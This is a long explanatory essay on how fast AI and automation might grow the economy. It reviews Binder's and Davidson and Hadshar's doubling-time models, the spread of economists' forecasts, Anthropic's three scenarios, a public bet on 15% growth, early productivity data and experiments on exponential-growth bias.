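A delay costs more when growth is fast, because the materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more capital in the meantime. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, shows this with a one-sector economy. If capital produces p times its own value in new capital each year, nothing wears out, and each addition comes into use after L years, the growth rate λ has to satisfy

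λ = p e^(−λL)

With p equal to 1, output doubles in 8.3 months if there is no construction delay and in almost a year if there is a six-month delay. Making capital twice as productive would halve the doubling time without the delay, but would shorten it only to 7.3 months with the delay. Once growth is very fast, faster construction therefore helps more than better machines.

Binder's average delay of six months for buildings allows about a year for construction, because builders add materials gradually, some of them shortly before the building is finished. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If the average delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before accounting for mining costs and consumption. So slow construction would not prevent rapid growth in the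 long run. It has a greater effect on the transition, where a one-year average delay more than doubles the time utilities need for their first doubling.

Permits could add years to the buildout. Binder argues that rules could slow it but are unlikely to stop it, because factories would move to places that allowed them, and those places would soon be much richer. That may be true over several decades, but it is little help in predicting when growth will speed up in a particular country.

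Part 3 also drops the assumption that production methods stay the same. A factory without people needs no offices, and cheap robots would make it sensible to use simpler equipment and more labor, as older methods often did. With free labor, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because industry has since been replacing workers with expensive machines. Combining these changes, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months without any consumption. He is most confident about removing the offices, which raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 before the other changes. He is less certain about the gain from replacing equipment with cheap labor, because he extrapolates from evidence on small wage changes to a world where labor is almost free.

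#### Who would buy the output?

Output could double every year without consumers having to use most of it, because while the economy is growing as fast as possible, most of the buyers are other producers. A mine buys excavators, the excavator maker buys steel, and the steelmaker buys ore and electricity. Binder also points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

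There is enough demand for at least three doublings of output, which would already transform the world, but not for thirty. Owners invest because they expect somebody to want the final product eventually, so growth beyond that demand would need some other purpose. Binder mentions military competition, in which each country wants a larger industrial base than its rivals and can never be sure it has enough.

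#### How much would people save?

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects them to save far more if capital could double in a year. To estimate how much, he uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. In this model, output grows at the rate

(λ − ρ) / θ

where λ is the maximum reinvestment growth rate, ρ is the discount rate on future well-being, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. His results match a ρ of 10% a year and a θ of 1.5. At emergency use, λ is 0.59, so growth is 0.33 and people reinvest a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. Without any discounting, the doubling time would be 1.8 years instead of 2.2.

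In his shorter article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This is less than 2.2 years because it starts from a minimum doubling time of ten months, which leaves out some of the costs in his first post.

Competition between countries might push saving higher. Suppose two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. But voters might remove a government that asked them to accept today's living standards while output doubled every year.

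It is also unclear where the savings would come from. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that workers fund part of today's investment by saving from their wages. Automation could reduce those wages before the income from machines covers both repairs and further automation. Until it does, growth can't continue without workers' savings. Binder's model leaves this problem out because its planner can direct any output into investment, no matter who owns it.

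### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar doubling time with much simpler methods. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, telling each how to do the job better. Then robots replace those workers and build more robots. Eventually, molecular-scale machines build things faster than large machines can.

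The first stage would be a one-time gain rather than a new growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could rise about tenfold, with better workers doubling it, better-run companies tripling it, and office workers moving into manual jobs doubling it again. The tripling looks high. They assume that AI could bring ordinary companies up to the level of the best, but Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to management, research, computers and education. The rest comes from things such as location, pricing and errors in the data.

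For the second stage, they start from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. If each new machine started producing at once, the doubling time would be 1.4 years, because the new capital would help to make the rest. They expect better management by AI to reduce the doubling time to a year or less.

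The other estimate, from a self-described rough research note, starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so the note lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then cuts it to about one year because AI would also make the robots cheaper to produce. At one point, the note gives the likely doubling time as "a few years".

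The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems because the two calculations are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting that they compare output with capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both calculations also start from the cost of today's factories and assume that machines can run them without people.

The two works differ most on what happens after the first few doublings. Binder holds technology fixed in the first two posts, so doubling times settle at a constant length. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper with experience, as solar panels and other products have. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

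If each round of doublings were faster than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. Suppose the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and the doubling time kept halving after every three doublings. However many doublings there were, they would take less than six years in total. Taken literally, the most optimistic learning rate in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation leads to doublings of less than a second, so they use living things as a check. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. From this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest robots might ever double is in days or weeks.

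Unlike a fruit fly, an automated economy would have to produce steel, chips and power lines to reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar note that if factories or any other kind of capital became cheaper more slowly than robots, that capital could hold back the rest. Binder's method is more useful for finding such a bottleneck because it tracks every industry's purchases, though only at the level of detail his sectors allow.

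### How many doublings the Earth could support

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. The economy as a whole has less room to grow, because it already uses far more energy than those robots do.

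Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, find that steady growth in energy demand would exhaust even the largest sources on Earth, including solar power and fusion fuel from the oceans, surprisingly soon. Uncertainty about how much coal or uranium is left hardly matters, because doubling the supply would only meet demand for one more doubling time. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%, which would shorten its doubling time from 23 years to five and cut the time left before any limit to about a fifth. A thousand years would become two hundred, so they overstate the change when they describe it as turning millennia into decades.

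Waste heat could become a problem even with unlimited fuel. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, whereas nuclear plants and fossil fuels add extra heat. Seven doublings would raise energy use from 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth to more than 1%, and if most of that energy came from reactors, the extra heat alone would warm the climate. If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, seven doublings would take about eight years.

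## How fast economists and AI developers expect output to grow

Binder's doubling times apply to an economy in which machines already do all the work. Economists and AI developers disagree about whether and how soon AI will create such an economy. Their forecasts for roughly the next ten years range from almost no change in growth to a doubling of output every two or three years.

### The range of forecasts

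In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points or less, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

The lowest estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) by at most 0.71% in ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks in the US economy that AI could help with (about 20%), the share of those that firms would find it profitable to automate within ten years (23%), the reduction in labor spending on each automated task (27%), and labor's share of costs (a little over half). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula. Their median estimate was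 that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.68 percentage points, about ten times Acemoglu's annual rate. Using earlier technologies as a guide, they also estimated that AI would add 0.8 points if it matched the digital boom of around 2000 and 1.3 if it matched electrification.

This formula can't give double-digit growth as long as AI helps with only a fifth of tasks. Even if firms automated all of that fifth and halved its labor cost, productivity would rise by less than 6% over the whole decade. Anyone who expects much more has to believe that AI will take over a far larger share of the work or speed up invention.

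The two highest estimates come from models in which AI takes over most work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and got growth of about 18% a year. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, projects annual growth in world output of 30% by 2035 with its default settings. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not expect the United States to average 30% growth over the next ten years.

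Some people in the AI industry expect similar growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30% or more is possible. They also cite the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but the quotation doesn't specify how long a doubling would take, and two doublings in the decade would require growth of only 15% a year.

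Surveys give much lower numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarizes the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast was 2.5% growth in every group, including employees of AI companies. That is above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts, but far below 10%. The sample of AI experts is small, but their answers suggest that the industry's best-known growth forecasts are unusual even within the industry.

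| Forecast | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 35 |
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 34 |
| Median in the expert survey | 2.5% | 28 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7–3.3% | 21–26 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 4.2 |
| GATE (world output) | 30% | 2.6 |

For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, the table adds their productivity estimates to 2% growth without AI. This somewhat understates the effect on output, since firms invest more when productivity rises. Cunningham lists the 18% and 30% figures as additions to growth too, but they are the models' total growth rates, so the table doesn't add 2% to them.

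The survey also shows that the disagreement is not mainly about how capable AI will become. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent CEO and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that case, their median growth forecast was 3.5%, which doubles output in 20 years. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, which correspond to doubling times of 70 and 10 years.

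Many of the economists justified their forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. That is a good reason to expect slow growth in 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to put the AI of 2030 to use. To defend a forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050, an economist also has to expect some lasting limit, such as an aging population, scarce energy or work that people continue to do themselves.

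Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that economists and technologists differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast about 2040 joked that economists would call a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI people would call it insanely low.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

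Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows double-digit growth, or even output doubling every year, if machines can replace workers. But they argue that growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years would require five assumptions to hold at once, which they consider extremely unlikely.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But the assumptions are not independent. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, so multiplying the chances understates the likelihood of fast growth.

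#### Fast automation across the whole economy

An AI system may be able to do a task for years before most firms let it. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Imas and his co-authors argue that the timing of AI's effects may depend on two thresholds: competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms. A system that drafts a good contract has passed the first threshold, but somebody still has to negotiate the terms, get the contract approved and make sure the work gets done.

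Tamay Besiroglu, who built GATE with Erdil and others, replies in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth has sped up this much before, after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. He also points to double-digit growth in countries catching up with richer ones. His opponent in the debate warns that a model becomes less trustworthy the more conditions differ from those it was built to explain. History shows that large accelerations can happen, but the earlier ones took centuries, so they don't help much with a forecast for the next 15 years.

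A better reply is that AI can help companies adopt it. An AI system can rewrite a company's software and train its staff, whereas people had to redesign factories themselves to make use of electric motors. A speaker on the Epoch podcast also claims that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not yet appeared. That may be true of office work, but adoption will be harder in factories, hospitals and building sites, which need new equipment as well as new software.

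#### Continued spending on what machines produce

Goods that become cheaper can make up a smaller share of GDP if people spend the savings on something else, as in the example of computing and nursing. Imas expects spending to move toward goods and services that customers value partly because a person made or provided them. On the supply side, Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* draws on a forthcoming book, *Messy Jobs*, to argue that a job can survive even if AI automates most of its tasks. Moll and Imas also mention scarce physical inputs.

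A simple formula shows how much such bottlenecks could matter. Suppose every unit of output takes fixed amounts of several kinds of work, so that more of one cannot make up for less of another. People have to do a share h of the work themselves, and machines speed up the rest by a factor of s. The labor needed for one unit falls from 1 to h + (1 − h)/s, so the same workforce can produce

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

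times as much. If a quarter of the work stays with people, infinitely fast machines reduce the labor needed to a quarter, and output rises fourfold. It can't rise further, because everyone is now doing the work that machines can't do.

| Share of work left to people | Growth in output if machines are 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast | Doublings before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
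| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold | 1 |
| 25% | 3.1-fold | 3.9-fold | 4-fold | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| None | 10-fold | 100-fold | No limit | No limit |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example like the one in the first row, in which AI makes writing a hundred times faster but the economy only doubles because people still need buildings. If people still do a quarter of the work, going from machines ten times as fast as people to infinitely fast ones adds less than a third to output. Cutting people's share from 25% to 5% raises the maximum possible output fivefold.

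But this kind of bottleneck limits how far output can grow without limiting how quickly it gets there. If output grew fourfold in ten years, it would grow 15% a year and double every five years. The same rise over thirty years would mean growth of 4.7% a year. Output could therefore grow at double-digit rates for a decade even if people still did a large share of the work, as long as firms automated the rest quickly enough.

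The limit also rises if people can substitute one kind of work for another. With an elasticity of substitution σ below one, and workers free to move, infinitely fast machines raise output by a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table assumes σ = 0. If people still do a quarter of the work, output can grow at most 4-fold at σ = 0, 16-fold at 0.5 and 32-fold at 0.6. There is no limit when σ is 1 or higher. Economists don't know σ well enough to say whether leaving a quarter of the work to people would stop growth after two doublings or five.

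This helps to explain a surprising result from Epoch AI's GATE model. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of them. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, so by the formula, fully automating 30% of the work could raise output about two and a half times, enough for five years of growth at 20%. According to Cunningham, GATE also gives 12% growth when AI has automated 40% of tasks, so the growth rate depends heavily on other settings.

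Scarce materials raise a similar problem. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the resources now in use could not support even a century of 3.5% annual growth, which would make the economy about thirty times as large. Explosive growth would make it that large in 13 years. Tom Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, who take such growth seriously, could reply that people have always found substitutes, but explosive growth would leave only an eighth of the time to find them.

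#### Buyers for the output and firms willing to invest

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses an economy that produces only fish and coconuts to show how a lack of demand can reduce output. The owners of the nets and ladders each consume ten of each a day and want no more, while workers spend all their wages. If nets start to catch fish on their own, workers move to harvesting coconuts, fish become cheaper, and output rises. But if machines then harvest the coconuts too, the workers have no wages to spend. Unless the owners start to want something else or share their income, output falls to what the owners eat, although the machines could produce far more.

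Few real owners are this easily satisfied, and those who are can still invest. While an economy is expanding as fast as it can, other producers make most purchases anyway. Governments could also tax the owners and pay the workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in Anthropic's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep office and professional workers' income at what it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no country has made transfers of this size in response to a new technology.

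Investment is a more serious uncertainty than a lack of buyers. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, output grows by either 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Output would double in about six years at the higher rate and 32 at the lower.

#### No destructive cyber incidents

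Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents will not destroy much economic value. They would have to do enormous damage to keep a fast-growing economy from growing 10% a year. If output is growing 15% a year, an attack that destroys a tenth of it sets the economy back nine months. To slow growth from 15% to 10%, attacks would have to destroy a further 4% of output every year.

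They could have a larger effect by making firms and governments afraid to give AI control of important systems, which would slow automation. A catastrophe could also end growth, and some economists in the expert survey mentioned war, social collapse and the risk that AI destroys humanity. Without such a catastrophe, this seems the least important of the five assumptions.

#### Automated research

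Growth would be much faster if AI did the work of researchers, because better technology would raise output, which could then fund more research. But a shortage of researchers may not be what limits growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* discusses work by Fort and her co-authors, who find that companies still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. Trends common to all firms have been slowing their growth, and more ideas would not necessarily reverse those trends.

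Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI labs run short of computing power for experiments before they run short of people. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the program about five times faster. By that guess, doubling the computing power would speed up the work by about 60%. Laboratory sciences also have to wait for physical experiments. EconoTimes' article on the two thresholds mentions scenarios in which AI does all the nonphysical work of research, and output only doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics.

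These arguments make it less likely that automated research alone would cause an explosion, but they don't rule out a large increase in the pace of discovery. Double-digit growth may not require such an increase. Binder gets doubling times of one to three years with technology held fixed, and growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches double digits with almost no contribution from research.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

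Korinek and colleagues built a model that projects the US economy up to 2030 from assumptions about AI. Its inputs include the share of tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, how much more productive it makes them, and how often it does the work alone.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can help with in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
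| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Continuous growth rate in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate (years) | 29 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 12% of all work (30% × 40%) and raises productivity there by 57%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45, and then by labor's 60% share of income, gives a productivity gain of 3.2% for the whole economy, close to the model's 3.1%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, mainly because higher returns lead investors to add almost 14% to the country's capital.

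How strongly capital would respond to higher returns is uncertain. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21% above its path without AI if capital responds weakly and 43% above it if investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old rate of return.

All three scenarios begin in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could help with 14% of tasks at that point and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, this share has to reach 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. To reach 30%, as the extreme scenario requires, the use of AI at work has to double every nine or ten months for three and a half years.

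Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that they are not predictions. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. This omission would matter soon afterward. In their model, AI can reach at most 62% of tasks. With the other 38% left to people, the bottleneck formula limits the rise in output to about 2.7-fold if the different kinds of work come in fixed proportions, and to sevenfold at the model's elasticity of 0.5. Growth at the extreme scenario's pace would reach these limits in roughly 6 to 13 years unless robots took over manual work.

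The extreme scenario also shows that double-digit growth does not require all five of Moll and Imas's assumptions. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, so nearly all the extra growth comes from automating existing work and from investment. Anthropic says this scenario would likely require AI systems that improve themselves. The model does not simulate self-improvement and uses it only as a reason to set high values for AI's abilities.

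Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the model's extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated what the data already show. At least two argued that AI might speed up technological progress more than the model allows. Korinek and colleagues agree that their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

#### What American adults expect

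In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They put each person's answers into the model and calculated the growth those answers implied, rather than asking for a growth forecast.

In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI and grew 5.3% a year, close to the substantial scenario. At that rate, output doubles in 13 years. The middle half of the results ranged from about 3% growth, which doubles output in 23 years, to about 10%, which doubles it in 7. A quarter of the respondents therefore gave answers that imply a doubling time of about seven years or less.

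The answers about AI itself varied just as much. About 30% of respondents thought it would save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half. 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% said it never would.

The growth figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, a minority of the sample. They leave out anyone who was unsure about a question, and those people may have had different expectations. The results also depend on the model's other settings, which Korinek and colleagues took from the substantial scenario.

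### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet against William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who thought very fast growth was a real possibility. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. At that rate, output per person would double in about five years.

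Growth is measured from the highest level that GDP per person had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession does not count. If output per person fell by 10% and then rebounded by 16%, it would be only 4% above its old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as people.

The odds are 4:1, with $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000. A bettor who cares only about the expected payoff should bet on fast growth if its chance is above 20%, and against it if the chance is lower. The bet therefore doesn't require MacAskill to think 15% growth is likely or Moll to think it is impossible. Someone betting on fast growth might want a chance well above 20%, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or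 similar risks.

Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, the side betting on fast growth would narrowly win, since output per person rises by about 16% over the year to 2030. But that side could lose even if growth were extraordinary by past standards, because growth of 14% every year would double output per person in 5.3 years without ever meeting the bet's condition.

### What the data show so far

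The American economy is not yet growing unusually fast. Output grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), despite double-digit growth in business spending on technology. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate for the third quarter was much higher, but one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

People who expect a boom have found more encouragement in productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. At those rates, productivity would double in 26 and 50 years. Brynjolfsson reasoned that output had kept growing even though employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, rather than the 584,000 first reported. When he wrote in February, forecasters expected growth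 of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures that Brown charted later in 2026 show much weaker growth, so Brynjolfsson's estimate was probably too high.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compared industries on six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where productivity growth sped up. According to the analysis, a better explanation is that firms had kept more workers than they needed and then let them go. But the industry data end in 2024, so they can't show the effect of the much more capable systems released since.

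The clearest effect of AI on GDP so far comes from building the computers and data centers it runs on. Spending on them reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double the earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The part spent on imported chips and equipment adds nothing to US GDP, because imports do not count toward it.

Under all three of Anthropic's scenarios, AI would have only small effects on productivity in 2026. If people use AI for 1.4% of all work and it makes them 35% to 57% more productive at that work, productivity across the economy has risen by only 0.3% or 0.4% in total. An increase that small is easy to miss among ordinary revisions to the data, and Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios mostly diverge after 2027. The use of AI should differ between them sooner. By mid-2027, the assumed share of all work involving AI is about 4.5% in the extreme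 scenario, compared with 1.9% in the modest one.

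## Why people misjudge exponential growth, and what helps

Most people underestimate how large a compounding quantity becomes, a tendency psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. As a result, two people can accept the same growth forecast and still picture very different futures. The bias does little harm while output grows by 3% a year, but it would lead to serious mistakes if output doubled every two years.

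### Seeing a straight line instead of a curve

Suppose output starts at 1 and doubles every two years. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 and extends that growth in a straight line adds another 1 every two years and expects output of 6 after ten years. Output actually reaches 32, because it doubles five times.

Many people's estimates fall somewhere between the line and the curve. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe them with a model in which a person compounds only part of the growth and adds the rest in a straight line. If a quantity grows by a fraction i in each of n periods, the person expects it to grow by a factor of

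(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α)in

where α measures accuracy. Someone with an α of 1 gets the right answer, and someone with an α of 0 sees a straight line. In the example, i is 1 and n is 5, so an α of 0.5 gives 1.5^5 + 2.5, or about 10.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of the straight line and the true curve, but that is a different formula. With equal weights, the average gives 19 in the example and never falls below half the true value. In Levy and Tasoff's model, the person applies too low a growth rate in every period, so the error compounds and the estimate has no such lower limit.

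The size of the error also depends on the period used to state the growth rate. Over ten years, a straight-line projection gives sixfold growth if the rate is stated as 100% every two years, 5.1-fold if it is 41.4% a year and 4.5-fold if it is 2.93% a month, although all three rates describe the same growth. Levy and Tasoff point out that lenders therefore have a reason to quote rates for short periods. A leading British payday lender advertised its loans at 1% a day. A debt that compounds at that rate grows nearly 38-fold in a year, while a straight-line projection gives less than fivefold.

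The table applies the model to annual growth rates. The third column uses an α of 0.53, the median in Levy and Tasoff's survey of Americans.

| Doubling time (years) | True growth factor after 10 years | Estimate with α = 0.53 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 (3% a year) | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 9.2 | 5.1 |

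At the world's present growth rate, even a straight-line projection is only 3% too low after ten years, so everyday experience of economic growth gives people little reason to correct the error. With a two-year doubling time, the projection is 84% too low. The bias also makes people miss most of the difference between fast and very fast growth. After ten years, an economy that doubles every two years would be 12 times as large as one that doubles every seven, but someone with an α of 0.53 would expect it to be only about four times as large.

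### What the experiments found

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) ran what seems to have been the first published experiment on the bias. They asked people to continue exponential series of numbers and graphs by intuition, and it was not unusual for two thirds of the answers to be below a tenth of the correct value. Their model assumes that people notice only a fraction β of the continuous growth rate. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which restates their results, β was typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 treats a two-year doubling time as a ten-year one. They therefore expect output to double in ten years, which is less than even a straight-line projection would give, when it will actually grow 32-fold.

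Levy and Tasoff object that this model implies errors even over a single period, before anything has compounded. But about three quarters of the people they tested correctly answered that $100 growing at 4% for one period becomes $104.

Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in household finances, using American surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people to estimate the interest rate on a loan from its repayments, and 98% gave too low a rate. People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and had less wealth. In a later study, they found that people with larger errors had paid higher interest on personal loans, and that the gap narrowed when the law made lenders disclose annual rates.

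The survey question is an imperfect test of whether people understand compounding. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays $200 in interest, which looks like a rate of 20%. The actual rate is about 35%, mainly because the borrower owes the full $1,000 for only the first month. A person could miss this and still understand exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff add that respondents answered only one such question and got no reward for answering it well.

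McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found that most participants expected a retirement account to grow in a straight line over 40 years, so they underestimated the cost of waiting to save. Other researchers have found the same bias in estimates of pollution, the spread of disease and economic growth.

#### A representative American sample

Levy and Tasoff recruited 569 people from a panel chosen to represent the US population. In one question, participants had to give the value of $100 after it grew by 10% in each of 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while adding $10 each period gives $300. They had a week to answer, could use any help they liked and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy.

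A third of them had an α of zero, and only 4% answered as an unbiased person would. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education. But the stakes were much lower than in a real mortgage or pension decision, and the estimates for individuals were not very stable. Of the 126 people who had an α of zero on the first set of questions and received no extra help, 62% did so again on the second.

Among people with similar incomes, ages and education, those with no bias had 55–90% more savings than those with an α of zero. This doesn't prove that the bias reduces saving, since people with more money may have learned more about compounding. The comparison also covers only the 296 participants whose finances were on record. Goda and colleagues (2015) similarly found, in another representative sample, that about a third of Americans ignored compounding completely and that people without the bias had about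 40% more retirement savings.

#### Overconfidence

People who knew about their own bias could ask for help. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested whether they would by giving 96 college students 32 questions each in a laboratory, without calculators or phones. Each student could earn up to $25 for accuracy on one question, chosen at random. An answer 50% too high or too low earned nothing.

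Students without help earned an average of $11.33. They should have been willing to pay at least $13.67 for the correct answer, but their average offer was $5.70. By this measure, 86% of students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident. The experiment covered a single group of colleges, so the exact share may not apply elsewhere. Still, this overconfidence helps to explain why a market for financial advice hasn't removed the problem.

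Knowing about the bias in general doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. Schonger and Sele ran their experiment in late March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about the exponential spread of the coronavirus. More than four fifths of their participants expected most others to give answers that were too low, but most of them gave such answers themselves.

### Which remedies work

#### Doubling times

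Schonger and Sele tested whether people understand growth better when they are given the doubling time instead of the growth rate. The 227 participants were nearly all students at Swiss universities, in fields such as law, medicine and architecture. They imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated the number after 30 days without a calculator. One group saw growth rates and the other saw the equivalent doubling times.

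| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with growth rates | Median answer with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster to the slower rate | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times helped a lot. For the faster disease, they raised the median answer 17-fold and cut the share of people who answered too low from 90% to 67%. But the median was still a quarter of the correct figure. That median equals 1,000 doubled eight times, but 30 days contain ten doublings, so missing two could account for the whole error.

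The third question is the closest to comparing a two-year with a seven-year doubling of output, and doubling times helped least on it. Slowing the spread avoids almost all of the million cases, because the slower disease causes so few. Yet the median answer was only 82,000, and 87% of people in the doubling-time group answered too low, compared with 94% in the other group.

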